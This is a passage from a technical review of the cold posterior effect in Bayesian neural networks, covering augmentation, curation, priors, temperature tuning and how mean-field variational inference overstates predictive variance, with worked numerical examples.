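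They therefore predicted that networks whose outputs change less under augmentation need less cooling. They tested this with group convolutions, which are layers designed to respond consistently to flips and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the usual flips and crops significantly lowered the best temperature for a standard ResNet-20, but hardly changed it for a version with group convolutions. A small four-layer network was even closer to invariant. When trained with 150 fixed combinations of flips and quarter turns, it did nearly as well at the ordinary $T = 1$ as at its best temperature. Adding random rotations of 10 degrees, to which it was not invariant, made cooling necessary again.

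The experiments support the prediction, but they varied the network, whereas the theory is about the true function. A photograph of an otter still shows an otter when flipped, so the true labelling function barely changes under a flip. Taken literally, the formula then implies little or no cooling. It predicts a cold posterior for photographs only if "true function" means the best function the network can represent.

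Kapoor and colleagues varied the augmentation instead of the network. They found that, judged by NLL, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed no cooling with flips, for which $K = 2$. Crops, alone or with flips, have $K$ of around 100 and did best with $T$ between 0.01 and 0.1. AugMix, which mixes many kinds of distortion, did best at $10^{-4}$ or below. The best temperature falls as the augmented copies become more numerous and more varied. For flips and crops it lies between $1/K$ and 1, as expected if the copies count as more than one observation but fewer than $K$.

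### Changing one thing at a time

Noci and colleagues tried to separate the effects of curation, augmentation and the prior. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 with SGHMC, using a standard Gaussian prior and six temperatures from 0.001 to 1. Most runs used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with about 73,000 for training and 26,000 for testing. Human workers had also checked this set.

To control curation, they trained a smaller network on part of SVHN and used it to simulate the labellers. They softened its class probabilities because it was overconfident, then drew $S$ labels from them for each remaining image and kept the image only if all $S$ agreed. They varied the influence of the prior by taking random subsets of the data, since the prior matters more when there are fewer images. They kept the number of gradient steps the same for all subset sizes.

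| Change | Data | Does cooling help? |
|---|---|---|
| None (no augmentation) | SVHN and CIFAR-10 | No |
| Augmentation on | SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Simulated curation of the training set only | SVHN | No |
| Simulated curation of training and test sets | SVHN | Yes |
| Random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, no augmentation | SVHN | Yes, more with fewer images |
| Random subsets, no augmentation | CIFAR-10 | Hardly |

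The first row is a serious problem for the curation account. The training and test images in both data sets were carefully checked, yet $T = 1$ was close to optimal without augmentation. If agreement among labellers made $T = 1/S$ optimal, switching off augmentation should not have mattered. The rows on simulated curation agree with Aitchison's simulation, where cooling also helped only with a curated test set.

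However, the settings listed for the curation runs include augmentation. If that is correct, the runs did not test curation alone. The listing may be a mistake, because augmentation alone produced the cold posterior effect on SVHN, while the runs that curated only the training set showed no effect.

Small subsets of the film reviews and of the handwritten digits in MNIST also showed the effect without augmentation. Noci and colleagues then drew points from two Gaussian clusters whose best boundary is a straight line, and used full gradients to fit a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Cooling again helped more with fewer points, and with 32 points the network's boundary between the classes was simpler at $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$.

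### Which causes are sufficient, and is any necessary?

Data augmentation is enough to produce the cold posterior effect in standard image classifiers with the softmax likelihood. This is the best-supported result here, because several groups switched augmentation on and off with the same outcome, and stronger augmentation required lower temperatures. Augmentation is also the main cause of the original CIFAR-10 result. It does not always produce the effect, since Bachmann and colleagues nearly removed the effect with an almost invariant network, and Kapoor and colleagues did so with a different label model.

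Overestimating label noise is also sufficient to produce the cold posterior effect, and the regression example shows this conclusively because its inference is exact. The evidence for curation is weaker. Simulated curation can produce the effect when the test set is also curated, but the real curation of CIFAR-10 and SVHN did not produce it without augmentation. Curation probably adds to the effect in some data sets, as the galaxy data suggest, but does not explain most of it.

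The cold posterior effect can occur without any of these causes. The small SVHN subsets are the clearest evidence, because they involve no augmentation and their labels are as reliable as those of the full set, where $T = 1$ was fine. The film reviews are weaker evidence, since Izmailov and colleagues found no effect there with HMC.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the wrong level of aleatoric uncertainty causes the effect in all of these cases, since the prior over weights also implies some level of label noise. This is hard to refute, because almost any benefit from sharpening can be described as correcting for too little confidence in the labels. Shrinking a data set at random leaves its labels as clean as before and changes only how much the prior influences the posterior, so under this explanation the error for the SVHN subsets would have to be in the prior.

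## Is the prior to blame, and is tuning the temperature legitimate?

On the small SVHN subsets, cooling helped even though the labels were clean, which suggests that the prior is to blame. Nearly everyone uses the default isotropic Gaussian prior, which has the same variance in every direction in weight space. If a better prior made $T = 1$ the best temperature, the cold posterior effect would come from a modelling mistake that we know how to fix. Otherwise people will keep tuning $T$, and it will matter whether the tuned posterior still counts as Bayesian.

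### What a Gaussian over weights implies about functions

Nobody has prior beliefs about individual weights, so it makes sense to judge a prior by the functions it makes likely. The prior's variance mainly controls how confident those functions' predictions are. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. With three layers, doubling the prior's standard deviation therefore makes the logits eight times as large. In a two-class problem, this increases a logit difference of 1 to 8, which raises the favoured class's probability from 0.73 to 0.9997.

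According to *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024), adding layers to a network with Gaussian weights makes its outputs more heavy-tailed, so extreme outputs are more common than under a Gaussian.

Independence between weights also affects image networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. If the weights in a filter are independent, the spread of its response to a patch depends only on the sum of the squared pixel values, not their arrangement. Under such a prior, a smooth patch of sky and a patch of static with the same sum give the same spread of responses, although photographs contain many smooth patches and hardly any static.

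Many researchers accepted Gaussian priors because they expected the architecture, not the prior, to encode assumptions about the task. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes this view and notes that early studies on small networks found no conclusive evidence against Gaussian priors. The cold posterior effect led researchers to question these priors again.

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, sampled ResNet-20 posteriors on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of prior variances and temperatures. Draws from the prior were more confident when the variance was larger, but at $T = 1$ the posterior had low confidence on the training images at every variance. With enough cooling, its confidence reached 99%, even under a prior whose draws had confidence near 10%, the minimum with ten classes. A confident prior therefore doesn't guarantee a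 confident posterior, and a fix has to change more than the variance of the Gaussian prior.

### Heavy tails and neighbouring pixels

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) looked for a better shape for the prior by inspecting the weights that SGD finds without one. In a fully connected network and a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, closer to a Laplace distribution. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights were somewhat heavy-tailed in the early layers and nearly Gaussian in the later ones. Weights at neighbouring positions in the same filter were correlated, more strongly in later layers.

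They chose priors to match these observations. The Laplace and Student-t distributions have heavy tails, so they penalize large weights less than a Gaussian does. Relative to a weight of zero, a weight five standard deviations out adds 12.5 to $U(w)$ under a Gaussian prior and 7.1 under a Laplace prior with the same variance. For filters, they used a Gaussian with covariance $\exp(-d)$ between weights $d$ pixels apart, which gives adjacent weights a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter a correlation of 0.06. For each setting, they ran five minibatch chains of 2,700 epochs and kept 250 networks from each chain.

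In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors lowered the error and the NLL in nearly every case on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With these priors, cooling no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Temperatures above 1 hurt too, so $T = 1$ was about right, as Bayes' rule requires. Calibration improved on FashionMNIST but got worse on MNIST.

In convolutional networks, the trained weights were also heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed priors usually predicted worse than Gaussian ones. At $T = 1$ all the priors performed about equally. Cooling improved predictions under the Gaussian priors and worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones. A prior that removes the cold posterior effect is an improvement only if it also predicts better at $T = 1$, and the heavy-tailed priors removed the effect only by making the cooled posteriors worse.

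In the ResNet-20, the correlated prior had the opposite effect: it enlarged the cold posterior effect because it predicted better than the isotropic prior, especially at low temperatures. These runs used data augmentation, and without it the cold posterior effect almost disappeared. Fortuin and colleagues conclude that a bad prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, and that their ResNet results are compatible with a bad likelihood. That seems right, and it also means that copying the shape of trained weights is not a reliable way to choose a prior.

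Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found related evidence in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labels. They tested Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward of each action, and used no data augmentation. Performance on a set of small video games rose as they lowered $T$ from 1 to 0, even on the game for which they had tuned the other settings at $T = 1$. The trained weights again looked more like a Laplace than a Gaussian distribution, and a Laplace prior improved performance with almost no extra computation. But the prediction errors fitted neither the Gaussian that the likelihood assumes nor the logistic distribution that others have proposed, so the likelihood was wrong as well as the prior.

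### Priors that favour confident predictions

Marek and colleagues tried to get the benefit of cooling from the prior itself. They started from Kapoor and colleagues' Dirichlet idea, which uses a factor for each training image to favour weights that predict some class with high confidence. This factor does not give a valid prior when applied directly to weights. As one bias in the last layer grows without limit, the probabilities of the other classes approach zero and the density goes to infinity, so the total probability is infinite too.

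Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this with a Gaussian approximation. Marek and colleagues showed that the approximation amounts to a valid prior combined with a quadratic likelihood, and that neither part alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The prior alone therefore does not explain the earlier success at $T = 1$.

Their own version, DirClip, stops rewarding a class probability for being small once its logarithm falls below a limit $v$, such as −10 or −50:

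$$\log p_{\text{DirClip}} = (\alpha - 1) \sum_{c=1}^{C} \max\left(\log p(c \mid x, w),\, v\right) + \text{const.}$$

Multiplying this by an ordinary Gaussian prior gives a valid distribution. With $\alpha = 1$ the extra factor has no effect, and a ResNet-20 trained with augmentation reached 88% accuracy on the training images and 89% on the test images. Smaller values of $\alpha$ raised these to 99% and almost 94%. These results nearly match those of a cold posterior, but they use the standard softmax likelihood and $T = 1$.

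The new factor makes sampling difficult because its gradient pushes the network towards whichever class it already gives the highest probability, whether or not that class is correct. Chains with $\alpha$ below 0.8 that started from random weights ended at 10% accuracy, so Marek and colleagues had to start them from a network that already fitted every training image.

The NLL was also worse. Individual DirClip samples gave the true class a log probability below −10 on almost 10% of the test images, while samples from the cold posterior never did. Averaging over samples fixes this if at least one of them gives the true class a reasonable probability, but DirClip needed about 200 samples to reach the NLL that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

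Part of the trouble is that a Dirichlet factor rewards tiny probabilities, which is not the same as confidence. A prediction split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing for the third, can get hundreds of times the density of one that gives a single class 99%. Marek and colleagues therefore also considered a factor that depends only on the largest class probability:

$$\left(\max_c\, p(c \mid x, w)\right)^{1/T - 1}$$

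When the network's top class is the true one, this factor times the ordinary likelihood equals the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$. Take $T = 1/2$ and two classes. If the true class has probability 0.8, the new posterior and the cold one both use 0.64. If it has probability 0.2, the new posterior uses 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the cold one uses 0.2² = 0.04. This milder penalty for confident mistakes creates many local maxima in which samplers get stuck, so this prior is unusable in practice. Marek and colleagues accept that cold posteriors remain the practical choice. They show that cooling is not necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their alternative is harder to sample and needs far more networks for a good NLL.

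### How redundancy preserves the prior

With a fixed model, more data eventually overwhelm almost any prior. Large networks are different, because many combinations of their weights have no effect on the training outputs. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, begin with a linear network that has one input and $M$ hidden units:

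$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x$$

The data determine only the slope, which is a sum of $M$ products. If the slope is 1 and there are 100 hidden units, each product averages 0.01. The covariance between the two weights of a unit is also 0.01, and each weight's variance is almost the same as under the prior. The distribution of any single weight therefore seems unchanged by the data, even though the weights together give the right slope.

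In ReLU networks, several scaled copies of a hidden unit can together compute the same function as the original unit. The isotropic Gaussian prior depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so it gives the same density to every way of dividing the unit's squared weight among the copies. Because the network's function also stays the same, the posterior spreads over all these divisions.

More generally, a Gaussian approximation around a good solution has the same variance as the prior in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity. It explains why Izmailov and colleagues found that most individual weights had nearly the same spread in the posterior as in the prior.

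They checked these results with up to ten million posterior samples from 10,000 chains, mostly on small tabular data sets. Weights in the middle layers closely followed the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. Strong correlations between weights remained, so the data had still influenced the posterior. The predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains.

Kobialka and colleagues recommend the isotropic Gaussian because it respects many of the network's symmetries. This is a reasonable argument about weight space, but they did not vary the temperature, so we can't conclude from it whether the Gaussian gives the best predictions at $T = 1$. The argument does suggest being cautious about judging a prior by histograms of single weights, since these may reveal little about the function.

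Moving the weights in a direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged can still change the predictions for new inputs, and the prior determines how probable each of those predictions is. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied this in two-layer regression networks in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* They restricted the first layer's weights to a finite set of settings and put a Gaussian prior on the last layer's weights. The posterior predictive is then exactly a mixture of Gaussians, one for each first-layer setting, and can be computed without sampling.

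One experiment used 1,000 first-layer settings, constructed to fit the training data equally well but predict different values elsewhere. The variance of the predictions increased as the training set, the input dimension and the network width grew in proportion. This prior is artificial, because it puts all its mass on settings built to fit the data. When 200,000 settings were drawn at random from a Gaussian instead, there were signs that predictions become more certain with size. Still, the constructed case shows that the prior can remain influential as the training set grows, if the network grows along with it.

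### Cooling and underfitting

*The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only if it makes the posterior underfit, meaning that the posterior fits even the training data less well than it could. The proof is in the thesis that contains the paper, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024). It concerns tempered posteriors, in which only the likelihood is raised to the power $1/T$.

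Write $\lambda = 1/T$ and let $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ be an average over the tempered posterior. Raising $\lambda$ a little shifts mass towards weights with a high likelihood. The average of any quantity $f(w)$ therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with $\log p(D \mid w)$. Choosing the training loss for $f$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda\left[-\log p(D \mid w)\right] = -\mathrm{Var}_\lambda\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] \le 0$$

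Cooling lowers the average training loss unless every plausible weight setting fits the data equally well. If cooling slightly below $T = 1$ also lowers the test loss, then the cooled distribution has lower training and test loss than the Bayesian posterior. Zhang defines underfitting as the existence of such a distribution over the same weights, so the cold posterior effect can occur only when the Bayesian posterior underfits.

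In the toy example from the first section, the prior gave the two weight settings masses of 0.8 and 0.2, and the data changed them to 0.6 and 0.4. The second setting must therefore fit the data better, by 0.98 in total log-likelihood. Lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ changes the masses to 0.36 and 0.64. The average training loss, measured relative to the second setting's loss, falls from 0.59 to 0.35, and the probability of class A for a new input falls from 0.69 to 0.53. If the true class is B, the test loss falls from 1.17 to 0.76, so the original posterior was underfitting. If the true class is A, the test loss rises from 0.37 to 0.63, so cooling was a mistake.

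The theorem follows in a few lines from this definition of underfitting, and it does not identify what is wrong with the model. It is mainly useful for separating two kinds of misspecification. In Zhang's linear regression examples, where inference is exact, a cold posterior was best when the model assumed too much noise, and a warm one was best when it assumed too little. Calling the cold posterior effect a symptom of misspecification omits the second kind, which favors a warm posterior.

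A second result is more informative. Zhang proves that cooling slightly below $T = 1$ improves the expected test loss exactly when updating the posterior on one more example from the true distribution would, on average, improve the fit to the existing training examples. An extra example would hardly change a small model with plenty of data, and a very flexible model may already fit every training example, so neither should need cooling.

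Zhang's results mostly agree. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, the effect was strong with a very narrow prior (standard deviation 0.0005) and much weaker when the standard deviation was 1. The effect was also weaker in a larger network than in a small one, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite trend with size. Zhang points out that Wenzel and colleagues cooled the prior along with the likelihood, so the training loss did not have to improve as $T$ fell. That could explain the difference, but the networks, data and samplers also differed.

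The theorem also covers only small changes around $T = 1$, as Zhang acknowledges. Many published optimal temperatures are $T = 0.1$ or far lower, and a posterior could in principle get worse with slight cooling but better with much more.

### Is a tempered posterior an ordinary posterior?

Wenzel and colleagues regarded cooling as a departure from Bayes' rule. As Marek and colleagues summarise the objection, a cold likelihood is not even a valid distribution over classes, because its values add up to less than one. Wilson and Izmailov replied that tempering can be a reasonable adjustment when the model is misspecified. Zhang goes further and claims that every tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different model. The argument divides the tempered likelihood by its total and moves that total into the prior:

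$$p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T} = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}}{Z(x, w)} \cdot Z(x, w), \qquad Z(x, w) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, w)^{1/T}$$

The fraction is a valid likelihood because it sums to one over the classes. The new prior is $p(w)$ times the product of $Z(x_i, w)$ over all training inputs. For $T$ below 1, $Z$ is largest when the network is confident, so this prior favours weights that predict confidently on the training inputs, whether or not those predictions are correct.

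The algebra is correct, and it includes Aitchison's story of three labellers as a special case. With $T = 1/3$ and a cat probability of 0.8, the new likelihood is 0.985 and $Z$ is 0.520, as in that story. There, $Z$ was the probability that all three labellers agree and the image enters the data set. In that setting, it makes sense for an image to count as evidence about the weights before anyone looks at its label.

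Without such an explanation, $Z$ is harder to defend as a prior. It changes with $T$ and with every new input, so anyone who held it would have to revise their beliefs about the weights after seeing an unlabelled image. Bayes' rule allows a prior to depend on the inputs, as DirClip also does. But when $T is chosen for its validation score, the resulting prior doesn't express knowledge that anyone had before seeing labels.

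The rewritten model's likelihood is a sharpened softmax, so its Bayesian prediction has to average sharpened probabilities, but work on the cold posterior effect usually averages the original ones. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) treat the two averages as different predictions in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*.

For instance, suppose that at $T = 1/2$ two equally probable weight settings assign a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The usual prediction is their average, 0.75. Sharpening the probabilities before averaging gives 0.988 and 0.692, with an average of 0.84. The optimality proof from the first section, applied to the rewritten model, supports 0.84, not 0.75. Zhang is right that the distribution over weights is a legitimate posterior, but the usual prediction is not the Bayesian prediction for the rewritten model.

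### When misspecified models call for a warm posterior

Statisticians who work on generalised Bayes treat the exponent on the likelihood as a learning rate and do not expect it to be 1. They usually worry about overfitting, because the ordinary posterior may concentrate too quickly on a bad weight setting when none is correct. An exponent below 1, which means $T$ above 1, slows this concentration.

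Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes chooses the exponent by going through the training examples in order. For each candidate exponent, it forms a posterior from the examples so far and records the average loss of the sampled weights on the next one. SafeBayes then picks the exponent with the lowest total loss. Theoretical work also supports warm posteriors, which have an exponent below 1. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* proves that heavy-tailed priors achieve the best possible rate of learning at any such exponent.

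Image classifiers have not needed this. Fortuin and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 hurt performance with every prior they tried. Ng and colleagues explain the disagreement by the different aims and data of the two communities. Researchers in generalised Bayes want robustness and reliable uncertainty estimates for parameters, and they often work with small, noisy data sets and classical models. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning want good predictive scores on large data sets with almost no label noise. A temperature that works in one setting therefore can't be assumed to work in the other.

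Temperature may also matter very little. Ng and colleagues cite a result by Sumio Watanabe for the test loss averaged over training sets of size $n$:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{loss of the best weights} + \frac{T\,(a - b_T) + b_T}{n} + \text{smaller terms}$$

The constants $a$ and $b_T$ depend on the model and the true distribution. In a classical, correctly specified model with $d$ parameters, both equal $d/2$, so $T$ cancels and the second term is $d/(2n)$. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 at any temperature. Ng and colleagues note that McLatchie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by other means. Van der Vaart and colleagues stress that their proof requires a large sample, among other conditions.

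Neural networks don't meet the classical conditions, because many weight settings compute the same function. Watanabe's formula still applies, but researchers know $a$ only for a few simple models. Even when the model is correctly specified, nobody knows $b_T$ or how it changes with $T$. The formula also assumes that the number of examples grows while the model stays fixed. A ResNet-20 has several times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has images, so the large changes with $T$ reported for this network don't contradict these results.

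Pitas and Arbel are more sceptical about the benefits of tempering. Using Laplace approximations on realistic image models, they found that the coldest posterior was often the most accurate, and that where a wider posterior improved calibration, it reduced accuracy. They argue that a temperature is needed because Bayesian models are evaluated on held-out data, and the bounds on held-out error include a temperature parameter. They reject the idea that $T$ simply corrects a wrong prior or likelihood.

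### Choosing a temperature

The standard way to tune the temperature is a grid search, which samples a posterior at each of several temperatures and keeps the temperature with the best validation score. This optimizes predictive performance directly and needs no theory about why $T = 1$ fails. However, each temperature requires its own chain. Ng and colleagues report 327 minutes per temperature for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or 3,270 minutes for ten. The best $T$ can also depend on whether the score is accuracy or NLL.

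Ng and colleagues propose learning $T$ from the likelihood instead. They train one network with the sharpened softmax, adjusting the weights and $1/T$ together by SGD, and stop when the likelihood on a validation set no longer improves. They then sample a single posterior at that temperature. The whole procedure took 362 minutes, including 35 to find $T$. This was about a ninth of the time the grid search took, and the predictions were about as good.

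Their supporting theory covers linear regression, where $1/T$ rescales the noise variance and the data can determine it. In a classifier with a linear last layer, doubling $1/T$ and halving that layer's weights and biases leaves every sharpened probability unchanged, so the likelihood alone cannot determine $T$. The temperature the method finds must then depend partly on where training starts and when it stops, though it may still be a good one in practice.

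Rescaling the softmax of one trained network takes far less computation than either, since it needs no sampling. It never changes the predicted class, whereas tuning $T$ can, because $T$ changes which networks enter the average. The two adjustments can be combined by also rescaling the averaged prediction. A study that tunes $T$ for the Bayesian method but doesn't rescale the single network's softmax gives the Bayesian method an extra tuned constant.

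### What a gain from a tuned temperature shows

An improvement from $T = 1$ to some lower $T$ is evidence against the assumed model or the sampler, but not for averaging over a posterior, because the same improvement would appear if it were best to have no posterior at all. Marek and colleagues note that the cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as $T$ goes to zero. A temperature grid that goes low enough therefore includes something close to ordinary training, and on validation data the tuned posterior can hardly do worse than that setting, even if Bayesian averaging doesn't help.

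Comparing the best $T$ with $T = 0$ on the same grid can show whether the spread of weights around each solution helps prediction, provided both sides use the same number of networks, the same augmentation and a rescaled softmax. The spread helps if an intermediate temperature predicts better on fresh test data. Even then, its width was chosen using a validation score, much as an ensemble's size or a dropout rate might be. We could credit the width to Bayes' rule only if $T = 1$ did as well under a prior and likelihood chosen without the labels used to tune $T$. The heavy-tailed priors in fully connected networks come closest to meeting this condition, although Fortuin and colleagues got the idea for their shape from networks trained on the same kind of data.

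## Can the approximation itself create the effect?

Cooling can improve predictions even when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. This happens if an approximate posterior spreads its predictions more widely than the exact one does, because a lower $T$ then removes the excess. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, overestimates predictive variance in linear regression, on average over inputs like the training data. The result is surprising because the method is known for underestimating uncertainty, which it does for the weights.

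### One hundred weights, one input

Take a linear model that predicts $w^\top x$ from 100 weights, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. It has 1,000 observations, all at the input whose 100 entries are ones, so each observation is the sum of the weights plus noise. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = (I + X^\top X)^{-1}$$

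The mean-field fit has the same mean and gives weight $j$ the variance $s_j^2 = 1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$. Here every diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is 1,001.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
| a single weight | 0.99 | 1/1,001, about 0.001 |
| the prediction at the all-ones input | 100/100,001, about 0.001 | 100/1,001, about 0.1 |
| the prediction at an input of 50 ones and 50 minus ones | 100 | 100/1,001, about 0.1 |

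The observations determine the sum of the weights very precisely but leave each weight almost as uncertain as under the prior, because an increase in one weight can offset a decrease in another. The mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/1,001, which would be correct if we knew the other 99 exactly. It also treats the 100 errors as independent, so their variances add up to 0.1 for the sum. In the exact posterior, the errors are negatively correlated and nearly cancel.

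Cooling multiplies the covariance of a Gaussian posterior and of its mean-field fit by $T$, and does not change their means. At $T$ = 1,001/100,001, or about 0.01, the mean-field variance at the all-ones input equals the exact variance at $T$ = 1. Someone who tuned $T$ to match the exact predictions at this input would choose a cold posterior, although nothing is wrong with the model.

In this example, the error would barely change the test score. The noise in a new observation has a variance of 1, so the mean-field prediction has a total variance of 1.1 instead of 1.001, which raises the expected NLL by only 0.002. The error matters more when weights far outnumber observations. Suppose there are a million weights, and the 1,000 observations are all at an input with equal entries and a length of 1. The exact predictive variance at that input is 0.001, while the mean-field variance is 0.999,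 close to the prior's 1. This raises the expected NLL by 0.096, whereas the MAP estimate, which has no weight uncertainty, raises it by less than 0.000001.

Odgers and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with 1,024 weights, where mean-field inference at $T = 1$ scored far worse than the MAP estimate. They state that the mean-field predictive variance returns to the prior's as the number of weights grows, but this requires inputs of fixed length, which they don't mention. With all-ones inputs, each weight's variance stays at 1/1,001 however many weights there are.

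### The proof by harmonic means

Any Gaussian posterior has perpendicular axes along which it varies independently. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues $\delta_q$ of $\Sigma$. Let $a_{jq}$ be the squared component of axis $q$ in the direction of weight $j$, so that the $a_{jq}$ for each weight add up to one. Then

$$\text{exact variance of } w_j = \sum_q a_{jq}\, \delta_q, \qquad\qquad s_j^2 = \left(\sum_q \frac{a_{jq}}{\delta_q}\right)^{-1}$$

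The exact variance is a weighted arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues, and the mean-field variance is their harmonic mean with the same weights. In the example, every weight $a_{jq}$ is 1/100, one eigenvalue is 1/100,001 and the other 99 are 1, so the exact variance is 0.99 and the mean-field variance is 1/1,001.

The mean-field fit never overstates the variance of a single weight, because a harmonic mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean. Along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, however, the fit can be too wide and is never too narrow, because a harmonic mean is at least as large as the smallest value in it. If the prior has the same variance in every direction, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

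The main theorem extends this to the average over all training inputs. With $d$ weights, $n$ observations and unit variances, the average predictive variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(d - \sum_j \Sigma_{jj}\Big) \text{ for the exact posterior}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\Big(d - \sum_j s_j^2\Big) \text{ for the mean-field fit}$$

The second formula uses the fact that $s_j^2\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj} = 1$ for every weight. The mean-field variances have a smaller sum than the exact ones, so subtracting them leaves a larger predictive variance. In the example, the weight variances add up to 99 under the exact posterior and 0.1 under the mean-field fit, which gives average predictive variances of 0.001 and 0.1, respectively. The mean-field fit overstates the uncertainty about these predictions because it understates the uncertainty about the weights.

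The error reverses in directions that the data do not cover. The exact posterior keeps the prior variance there, which is the largest value any eigenvalue can have. The mean-field fit mixes this value with the smaller ones from directions that the data do cover, so its variance is always lower. The last row of the table shows this for the input of 50 ones and 50 minus ones, where recovering the exact variance would require raising $T$ to about 1,000. Cooling to 0.01 makes the error a hundred times worse.

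Odgers and colleagues also show that the two errors balance. The ratio of the mean-field predictive variance to the exact one averages exactly 1 across the axes of the posterior. In the example, the ratio is 99.9 along the data and 1/1,001 along each of the other 99 axes. When the data leave many directions uncovered, a shortfall of less than 1 in each of those ratios can therefore balance a very large excess in the one direction that matters for prediction.

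### Does the result carry over to networks?

The theorem covers only linear models with Gaussian noise, but these include regression on fixed nonlinear features, where the exact posterior can still be computed for comparison. Odgers and colleagues fitted a wavy one-dimensional curve with 16 bell-shaped features and then with 1,024. The exact predictions hardly changed, but the mean-field predictions went from close to exact with 16 features to far too uncertain with 1,024.

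They repeated the comparison on standard regression data sets with 500 features and 15 random splits. On training data and similar test data, the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones was below 1 under each of several distance measures. On test data from a range held out of training, the best temperature was higher and often above 1. The temperatures that best match the exact predictions would also give the best test scores if the model were right, which is less certain for real data than for simulations.

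The evidence for networks is thinner. The paper reports training two small networks on a sine curve with the mean-field optimiser IVON. The network with layers of 512 units had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with layers of 16, even where there were data. Without the exact posterior for either network, we cannot tell how much of the extra width is approximation error. The paper also points out that the loss of a trained network is typically steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest, the same structure that causes the problem in the worked example.

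In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, however, a mean-field ResNet-20 at $T = 1$ was among the best-calibrated methods on CIFAR-10, better calibrated than HMC, and did especially well on CIFAR-100. This result is hard to reconcile with predictions that are far too uncertain. But the mean-field run started from a network already trained with SGD and may have stayed near it instead of reaching the best mean-field fit, which is the only fit the theory describes.

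### Wide networks can lose the mean as well

Mean-field inference gets the mean prediction right in linear regression, but in a neural network, which multiplies the weights of successive layers together, the mean can also be wrong. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied networks of any depth with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function such as tanh, for which negating the input negates the output. They proved that, as the layers get wider and the data set stays the same, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior, while the exact posterior's predictions do not. In a test with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the layer had more than 1,000 units.

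The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, for which Coker and colleagues constructed a counterexample. The ReLU networks they trained still fitted the data less well as they grew wider. Their bounds are too loose to guarantee a collapse at commonly used widths. Coker and colleagues suggest that cooling may help by undoing this excessive pull towards the prior.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculated how much cooling this takes in a network with one hidden layer of $M$ linear units. To predict anything but zero, the approximation needs some weights with nonzero means, which add a penalty for distance from the prior. The smallest such penalty comes from using a single hidden unit and is proportional to $T\sqrt{M}$. The possible improvement in fit does not grow with $M$, so above a certain width the penalty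 exceeds the improvement and all the means are zero.

Lowering $T$ reduces the penalty, but the mean and the variance need different temperatures. Zhang and Randrianarisoa tempered only the likelihood and found that the mean recovers when $T$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, while the variance recovers only when $T$ shrinks like $1/M$. No temperature of the form $\tau/M^c$ recovers both. In their simulation, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. In the limit of a very wide layer, the temperature that gives the right mean leaves the variance at the prior's 0.5, and the temperature that gives the right variance doubles the mean to 2.05, which is the least-squares prediction without a prior.

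With a million hidden units, the temperature that corrects the variance in this simulation is about 0.0000026, so even a model with no faults can have an extremely low best temperature. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves a similar collapse to the prior for networks with one hidden layer and concludes that the objective needs a cooling factor.

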